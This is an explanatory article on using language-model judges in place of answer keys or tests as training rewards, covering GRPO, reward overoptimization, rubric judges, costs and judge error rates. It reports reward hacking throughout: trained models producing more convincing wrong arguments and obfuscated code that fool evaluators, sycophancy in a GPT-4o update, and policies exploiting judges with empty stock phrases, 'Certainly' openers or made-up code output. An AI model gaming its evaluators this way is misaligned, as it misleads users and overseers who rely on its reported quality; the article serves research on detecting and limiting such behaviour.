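# Language-model judges as substitutes for real outcome checks in AI training

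## Outcome checks, approval and what training on outcomes was meant to gain

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring each of its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and the score the "reward".

The reward can come from an outcome check, which tests the result itself. A program may compare an answer with an answer key or run code against a test suite, and a clinical trial may measure whether a treatment works. Here, outcome grounding means taking the training reward from such checks. Where the checks are slow or expensive, developers often use the verdict of a second language model, the judge, as the reward instead. The policy then earns reward whenever the judge approves, whether or not the output is right. Whether this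 substitution preserves the benefits of outcome grounding depends on what those benefits were and how training uses a reward.

### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

A language model writes by choosing one word or word fragment at a time at random, according to a set of probabilities, so it gives different answers when asked the same question several times. In each training step, the developers' software samples several outputs to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scored outputs more probable and the worse-scored ones less so. The model learns from its own attempts, so it needs no worked solution to imitate.

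A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives output i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Two brakes limit the change. One caps how much a single update can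 gain by making an output likelier or less likely than before. The other is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step, and ran 10,400 steps for the model it called DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

If all outputs in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The formula uses only rewards and has no term for correctness. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes.

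### One question scored both ways

Developers can train a policy on approval by having people rate its outputs directly. More often, they train a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a language-model judge supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

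Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models on competition-style mathematics problems with both kinds of reward. The answer-key reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge reward was the share of favourable votes when the judge's verdict was sampled eight times, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. The table applies both rewards to the question of how many positive divisors 360 has (the right answer is 24). The four outputs and the judge's votes are invented for illustration.

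| Output | Reward from answer key | Advantage | Reward from judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, in two terse lines | 1 | +1.73 | 0.5 (4 of 8 votes) | 0 |
| 18, in a neat derivation with one wrong exponent | 0 | −0.58 | 0.875 (7 of 8) | +1.60 |
| 20, without any working | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 (2 of 8) | −1.07 |
| 12, with an obvious slip | 0 | −0.58 | 0.375 (3 of 8) | −0.53 |

This judge ranks the correct answer above two of the three wrong ones, but a training step on its votes makes the neat wrong derivation more likely and does not reinforce the correct answer.

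A false positive is a wrong output that a judge or check accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If an answer needs more than half of the votes to be accepted, the judge in the table accepts one of three wrong answers, a false-positive rate of one third, and rejects one correct answer.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen without an evaluator. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a boat in a video game that collected reward by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target. Approval gaming is the form of reward hacking in which the reward is an evaluator's approval and the policy learns to win it without deserving it. The term doesn't imply intent, since updates like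 the one in the table are enough to produce this behavior if they happen often.

### What training on approval did

The problem is older than language-model judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against a reward model for a long time. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the "gold" standard. They used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized policies against the smaller models, the scores from those models kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

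The curve was regular enough to fit with a formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy at the start. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β moves the peak further out. Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all sizes of reward model. The better results of the larger ones thus correspond to a smaller β. More training data for the reward model also raised the gold score. A KL penalty of the kind found in GRPO did not help much: it had about the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

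The gold score in this experiment was itself the output of a model. The study therefore showed that a learned score and the standard it was built to imitate diverge under training, which is somewhat weaker evidence than a measurement against the truth. The policy improved by the gold standard up to a peak, then got worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the word "overoptimization" for the stage after the peak, where the true reward strictly decreases as the trained-on reward increases.

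Wen and colleagues used both correct answers and real people to test models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. An answer key determined correctness in the first task, and a full test suite, averaging 34 tests, did so in the second. The training rewards imitated human approval. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and another on general user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the suite. In a pilot study, human evaluators had usually checked programs this way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

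After training, 35 evaluators judged answers to the questions and 10 judged the programs. The outputs came from before and after training, and the evaluators did not know which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
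|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from verdicts on the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects more convincing errors, not a different mix of problems. The evaluators did not become careless either. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, which made errors harder to find by reading.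 These programs also often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Both models were small by later standards, with 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on true correctness and had evaluators judge a random 160 of the original 250 problems. This time correctness improved, while human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the approval-based rewards. On the reading questions, however, the reward covered only the choice of answer, and the accompanying explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

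This problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with whatever they proposed. OpenAI said the update's changes included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The turn to rule-based rewards

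By then two groups had published training methods that took the reward for some tasks from fixed rules. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in their paper on *Tülu 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reward function gives a constant, which they set to 10, if a program finds the output correct, and 0 otherwise. They applied it to about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

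Lambert and colleagues advised against mixing in a reward model's score because it made results more erratic in their experiments. The verifiable reward alone also gave better results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The gains from RLVR were moderate. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. They also saw overoptimization with the verifiable rewards. Policies that drifted further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all benchmarks, and some runs on the instruction-following prompts produced degenerate outputs.

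For mathematics, code and logic, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek rewarded a correct final answer or a passed test suite, plus the right format. They didn't use a reward model because they had observed that reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. They added that retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. With rule-based rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

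The later DeepSeek-R1 also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, where no rule determines whether a reply is good. The company did use reward models for that, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because more steps risked reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer technical report, includes an example of reward hacking in which the helpfulness reward model's score rose as training continued, while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

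The idea that rules are hard to game soon became something like a principle. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, wrote that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". Gupta and Joshi consider this too strong, since a checker is also a program and has its own failure modes. The claim is right about persuasion in the narrow sense, because a compiler treats a program the same way however confident its comments sound. But a program can compile and pass its tests without doing what the user needed, depending on what the tests cover.

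### Two separate gains

The case for outcome grounding combines two claims. One, about ability, is that training a policy on outcome checks should raise its true score, and raise it more than training on approval would. DeepSeek's result on the mathematics examination supports the claim that the score rises. Testing whether it rises more than it would with approval requires training two copies of the same model, one with each reward.

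The other claim is that training against an answer key does not reward making errors more convincing, because a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a clumsy one. The relevant measurement is how often evaluators accept the policy's wrong outputs before and after training, or how far the judge's score diverges from the true score.

Either gain can occur without the other. On the rising half of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, a policy trained on a stand-in for approval really improves, even though its reward already contains exploitable errors. By contrast, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model was trained on a reward that gave no credit for persuasion, and it did not improve at GSM8K. In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, using true correctness as the reward produced the first gain and much of the second.

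Their main experiment on programs complicates the second claim. The reward came from running two tests, not from convincing a person or model, so it was an outcome check in form. Yet after the policy trained on this reward, people accepted its wrong programs far more often. The two tests were easy and covered about as much as a hurried evaluator would, so they didn't penalize the errors such an evaluator would miss.

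## How a judge replaces an outcome check, and what it saves

An outcome check consists of a trusted standard, such as an answer key or a test suite, and a checker that compares the output with it. The two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used combined a weak standard with a reliable checker. Gupta and Joshi point out that a growing number of rewards lack one of these parts. A language-model judge can replace the checker alone or both parts, and the saving depends on which it replaces.

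### Which part of the check disappears

A reference-based judge still uses the answer key and replaces only the program that compares responses with it. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for such judges, defines the reward as R(q, gt, r), where q is the question, gt ("ground truth") is the known correct answer and r is the policy's response. For a reference-free judge the reward is R(q, r), and the task is much harder without the known answer. To reject 18 as the number of divisors of 360, a reference-based judge only has to see that 18 differs from the correct answer, 24, while a reference-free judge must find the wrong exponent in the derivation or solve the problem itself.

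A rubric judge grades responses against a written list of criteria for each prompt. The list replaces the answer key, and it may contain most of the key or none of it. For example, the criterion "states that 360 has 24 divisors" contains the correct answer, but a wrong derivation can satisfy "explains each step clearly".

Any of these judges can be the policy itself or a copy of it. The checker is then not independent, and a model that makes a mistake because it lacks some knowledge may well accept the same mistake when grading. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found a related effect when they used the policy's most common answer to each question as the answer key. Performance rose at first, then collapsed after the share of correct keys had steadily fallen. Training stayed stable when they left out the wrong keys.

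Two rewards in the table don't use a judge. One is this majority vote, and the other is from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which skips comparing answers and trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable.

| Reward | Standard | Comparison | Human work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Answer key or test suite | Fixed program | One answer or test suite |
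| Reference-based judge | Answer key | Language model | One answer |
| Rubric judge | Written criteria | Language model | One rubric, or one answer from which a model writes the rubric |
| Reference-free judge | The judge's own knowledge | Language model | None |
| Majority vote | The policy's most common answer | Fixed program | None |
| Probability of the reference | Answer key | None | One answer |

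### From the verdict to a number

The training software first builds the judge's prompt from instructions, the question, the policy's output and any reference answer or rubric. Developers can leave out material that might mislead the judge. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates slides and interactive lessons. Its visual judges receive only the rendered page and the traces of automated probes, not the policy's account of what it built. SAURON, the judge in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), assesses AI agents' work on multi-step tasks. It checks claims against the final state and the record of the agent's actions before using those claims to judge the rubric's criteria.

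The judge then writes a verdict, which the software converts into a reward. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score:

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y)

where x is the problem and y the solution. Verifiers had usually produced only a number. A generative verifier can write out its reasoning before the verdict. Since the reasoning differs from one attempt to the next, Zhang and colleagues could also run the verifier K times and average the results:

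r(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the reasoning in attempt i. They set K to 32. In one of their examples, a solution overlooks the word "each" and counts the price of two streaming services only once. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, and the generative one scored it 0.0015.

When the generative verifier picked the best of several solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, so no policy could adapt to the verifier's errors. The verifier needed no answer key in use because it had been trained on solutions already labelled correct or incorrect using answer keys.

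Judges can also give grades. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, had judges score outputs from 0 to 9 and used the expected score as the reward:

s = Σₓ x · p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to score x. This gives finer distinctions, which matter under GRPO. If 7 is the likeliest score for every output in a group, rewarding the likeliest score would make all advantages zero. Expected scores of 7.4 and 6.9 still separate two outputs. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), the researchers similarly used the confidence of a reference-based judge as the reward. The developers of CogEvol chose a cruder solution and added random variation of up to 0.03 to the advantages, so that equal scores don't cancel the update.

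A rubric needs one more step, because the judge gives a verdict on each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combined the verdicts as a weighted average:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds criterion j satisfied and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfall" criteria, which credit a response for avoiding a common error, 0.9. An answer key is the special case with only one criterion.

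Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, for a total weight of 2.9. A response that misses only the optional point earns 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, while one that misses only the essential point still earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. If every response in a group misses the essential point, GRPO reinforces whichever satisfies the most of the rest. With an answer key, it would reinforce none of them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric without fixed weights and having it return one rating from 1 to 10, which produced the best results overall.

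### Wider answer matching and written criteria

The first large benefit of using judges in training was that many more kinds of questions became usable. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 230,000 questions with short, human-written answers from websites, in subjects from physics to finance. Rule-based checkers often rejected correct answers to such questions. In one example, the reference answer for the work done in pushing a box was 4.9 J, and a rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity.

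Ma and colleagues considered a large model such as Gemini 2.0 too expensive for judging answers throughout training, so they used its verdicts to train a reference-based judge with 1.5 billion parameters. This judge receives the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the policy's response. It doesn't receive the derivation, so a persuasive one can't influence the verdict. The judge writes some reasoning and ends with true or false. A true verdict earns a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 if the answer and the reference differ in length.

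On 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the small judge agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, while the rules agreed 22.2% of the time. Because the sample left out answers that Gemini had rejected, the comparison covers only wrongful rejections, not wrongful acceptances. The judge was also trained on Gemini's verdicts, which gives it an advantage in this test.

The effect on training was much smaller. Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each checker. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model scored 60.1% when trained with the judge and 58.1% when trained with rules. On mathematics, where rules already work fairly well, it scored 50.4% with the judge and 50.0% with rules.

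Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, studied questions whose answers can't be checked against a short key. They had language models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. GPT-4o-mini then judged the policy's responses against these rubrics. The resulting policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, than a policy trained on ratings from 1 to 10 given without a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini also scored this evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from habits that this judge scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the relative gain was up to 7%.

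In a further experiment, the researchers tested how much human work the rubrics need. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated them on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
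| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Human-written rubrics were no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, so a developer who has reference answers can save experts the time of writing rubrics. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, scores fell by 3.9 points.

### What AI developers report

DeepSeek made only limited use of reward models for DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but for other tasks it has replaced reward models that output only a number with rubrics and a generative judge. The model being trained acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method needs only a small set of human annotations.

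The developers of the Chinese GLM models combine more kinds of reward. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes using fixed rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and a model that writes critiques. In its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), judge models or other evaluation systems gave pass-or-fail rewards even in mathematics, science and code, while general training combined rules, reward models and generative judges. The developers found that generative judges are harder to exploit than reward models but less consistent in their verdicts, so they kept the kind of reward model that DeepSeek dropped.

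Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes scoring criteria for more than 20 kinds of task. The scores come from rules, a judge with a reference answer, or a reward model without one. Moonshot also used explicit criteria to train Kimi K2, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

A judge can also compare responses with a reference answer that isn't known to be correct. For open-ended prompts, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) used a judge to compare each response with a reference answer and award −1, 0 or 1 if it was worse, similar or better. The judge also scored the tournament used to choose the references, so its own preferences determined the level of quality that responses had to beat.

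American developers have also used judges for training. RLAIF dates to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Liu and colleagues, used reasoning models as judges for safety training in 2024.

### Labels, time and computing

The number of labels a judge saves depends on whether people would otherwise supply one answer per question or grade every output. One answer key works for every output the policy produces for a question, and a developer may not need many keys. Alibaba used 3,995 questions with verifiers to train reasoning in its largest Qwen3 model, and the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. A reference-based judge needs the same keys as a program that checks answers, so it saves no labels, but it makes more of the existing ones usable.

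If people grade each output, the work grows with the length of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million outputs during training. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question. At that rate, grading all 5.3 million outputs would take about 266,000 hours, or a year's work for 133 people.

A judge's verdict costs far less than a human grader's. Liu and colleagues reserved 32 GPUs for their reasoning judges during a run of about 120 hours. The run had 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 outputs each, so a verdict took at most about 11 seconds of one GPU's time. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and a human grader $30, a verdict costs at most about 0.6 cents, while three minutes of grading costs $1.50.

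A judge saves even more when it checks the work of agents. In their post on the debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that a single attempt at a task can reach millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. One million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read. But a judge may not be able to take in the whole record at once. The judge in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 235 billion parameters and could take in 131,072 tokens, about an eighth of a million-token record. SAURON retrieves limited pieces of evidence from long records, so its verdict depends on finding the right ones.

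A judge also saves waiting time. Training steps run one after another because each step updates the policy that produces the next outputs. The 1,200 steps in the run by Liu and colleagues took about six minutes each. A check that added an hour to every step would extend the run from five days to 55. If each step had to wait six months for a patient's health outcome, the run would take 600 years. Developers can continue training while some results are outstanding, as the GLM-5 team did for slow agent tasks, but the policy then learns from outputs of its older versions, which can make training unstable. This approach may work for delays of minutes or hours, but is unlikely to work for delays of months.

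A judge can remove the wait for a laboratory or clinical result only by predicting it, so the reward depends on how well the judge can forecast an experiment that nobody has run. With agents that operate software through its screen, a judge doesn't remove the wait, because the agent still has to perform its actions. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a typical attempt at 50 to 200 actions and identify the interface's slow response as a bottleneck.

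A judge usually takes more compute than an outcome check, because a program can compare two short answers with almost none. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judges. The judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about a response of at most 2,048. Preparing such a judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, by the training times they give, in addition to the 3,840 it used during the policy's run. They limited reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the compute required, while judges without reasoning went up to 14 billion.

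The design of the reward multiplies the computation that judging requires. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, so a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria needs between 112 and 320 separate verdicts per prompt, while their version with one overall rating needs 16. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts, which would take a lot of computation if a developer did it for every output in training.

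Cost therefore pushes developers towards weaker judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also from Scale AI, compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of its verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B in 5.5%. GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run, which the researchers say is partly why weak judges remain common. Cheaper judges also led to more reward hacking in their training runs and in those of Liu and colleagues.

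### The argument that nothing else is practical

Kenton and colleagues argue that comparing costs is irrelevant for many tasks because there is no other practical way to get a reward. Nearly all tasks have elements that a program cannot check, and some tasks, such as good writing or open-ended research, consist almost entirely of them. Even in programming, a test suite can show that code works but not that another developer could maintain it. People could assess these qualities, but not quickly enough when agents make long attempts at a task. The researchers expect current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules for judging, audit the results and revise the procedure.

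The argument combines two obstacles to checking outcomes. No program or measurement can determine the quality of an essay, so a person or model has to judge it. A long software task or a medical treatment does have an outcome, but it is expensive or slow to check. In those cases, a developer can pay for real checks on some outputs and use a judge for the rest. Wang and colleagues call true labels "often prohibitively expensive", but their method buys them for 20% of the training samples.

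Even when training needs a judge, the judge's approval may not be a safe reward. Kenton and colleagues report that in every setup they tried, a policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to exploit them. They present debate, in which a second model criticizes each answer before the judge decides, as a way to make a judge more reliable when one is needed. Their mathematics problems had answer keys, so they could measure the errors but did not need a judge.

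Some developers also use judges where a check already exists. Training environments for agents that operate computers often come with rules that test whether the task succeeded. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that earlier studies either compared agents trained on a judge's rewards mainly with the untrained agent or with agents trained using other judges, or added the judge's rewards to the built-in rules. It describes itself as the first known study to train an agent with a judge in place of those rules and compare the two approaches.

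## Which judge errors training finds and amplifies

A developer can measure how often a judge errs on a fixed set of answers before using it as a reward. These measurements show which kind of error is more common, but they are a poor guide to what happens in training, because training shifts the policy's outputs towards whatever the judge rewards.

### Errors before training

Rule-based checkers mostly reject correct answers, while judges mostly accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi give these rates for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

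| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |

Rule-based checkers fail when a correct answer comes in an unexpected form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on one difficult dataset the checkers recognized only 78% of the correct answers. The problem grew with stronger policies and more varied questions.

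Some judges err mainly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for mathematics that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. One reference-free judge in their survey accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. A judge may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves in training, though this measurement compared different models and did not follow one through training.

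Some judges accept answers that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted ten such answers to questions from five datasets. Each was a punctuation mark, a blank space, or a stock phrase that announces a solution, with no solution after it. The judges were reference-based, so their prompts contained the correct answer. The table compares the results with the same judges' accuracy on ordinary answers in *VerifyBench*.

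| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Contentless answers accepted, average | Contentless answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Five of these judges have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary answers, but the share of contentless answers they accept ranges from 6% to 81%. The small judge that Ma and colleagues trained for General-Reasoner never receives the policy's derivation, yet it accepted one stock phrase as correct on 87% of the problems in one dataset. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer contentless answers than those with 32 and 72 billion, so larger judges were not reliably safer.

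Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their training runs, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, collapsed. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept rewarding them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became the same stock phrase. The survey also covers an experiment with another judge, in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty outputs. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether the policy found the flaw depended on chance.

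A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is still useful to know. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But an ordinary test set contains few empty answers, because untrained policies rarely write them, so a judge can do well on the test and still have a flaw that training later exposes.

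### Random errors slow learning

If errors were random, the error rates alone would predict their effect. Let a be the judge's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate, and let r* be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong output then earns an average reward of a, and a correct one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

E[r | r*] = a + J · r*, where J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward. If a share p of the outputs in a group is correct, the expected mean is a + J · p, and subtracting it leaves J · (r* − p). The false-positive rate a cancels out because it raises all rewards equally. A perfect check would leave r* − p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J, which statisticians call Youden's index.

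GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the average advantage of a correct output then exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. If half of the policy's answers to a question are correct, a perfect check has J = 1 and σ = 0.5, so the gap is 2. At the same accuracy, the error rates from MATH-500 give a gap of 1.8 for the rules (J = 0.90) and 1.0 for the judge (J = 0.50). If its errors were random, this judge would provide about half the signal of a perfect check.

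Rad and colleagues worked out that, over a long training run, the policy's share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, however noisy the reward. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. They summed up the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The policy must already produce a correct answer now and then, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

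To test this, Gupta and Joshi trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped some of the rewards at random. Performance rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs are finite, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. After two passes through the data, the model scored 20.8% with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

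Some models tolerate a lot of random error. The survey describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning.

Improvement under a noisy reward does not prove that the reward carried information. In another experiment in the survey, random rewards, for which J is zero, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families mostly did not show this gain, and researchers disagree about its cause. The training algorithm may have strengthened a useful existing habit, or the model may have seen the test problems before. It could reconstruct the rest of more than half of the MATH-500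 problems when given the first 60% of each. A developer who tests a judge by training this model on this benchmark could easily overrate the judge.

The derivation of J assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to be accepted and all correct ones are equally likely to be rejected. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested what happens without this assumption. They had the checker accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the model should have improved. Instead, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%. When they used a real judge as the reward, three models improved, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7%.

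### Errors that a policy can trigger

Real judges make systematic errors, which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* as errors that depend on the question or on some feature of the output. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts an answer because of its opening phrase will probably do so again, and a policy can learn to write that phrase.

They studied such errors on arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, so they could put one chosen error into the checker and still measure the true score. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when the checker made no errors.

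| Error in the checker | What the policy learned | Effect on the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No trick available | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | To use other formats | Delay |
| Rejects all answers in English | To answer in Chinese (Qwen), or to confuse the language detector with repeated words (OLMo) | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
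| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To begin with this word, then calculate mostly correctly | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Collapse |

False negatives did surprisingly little lasting harm. The checker that rejected English at first marked almost every correct answer wrong, but a policy could avoid the error by switching languages, and after that the rewards were accurate. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, no change of format or language helps.

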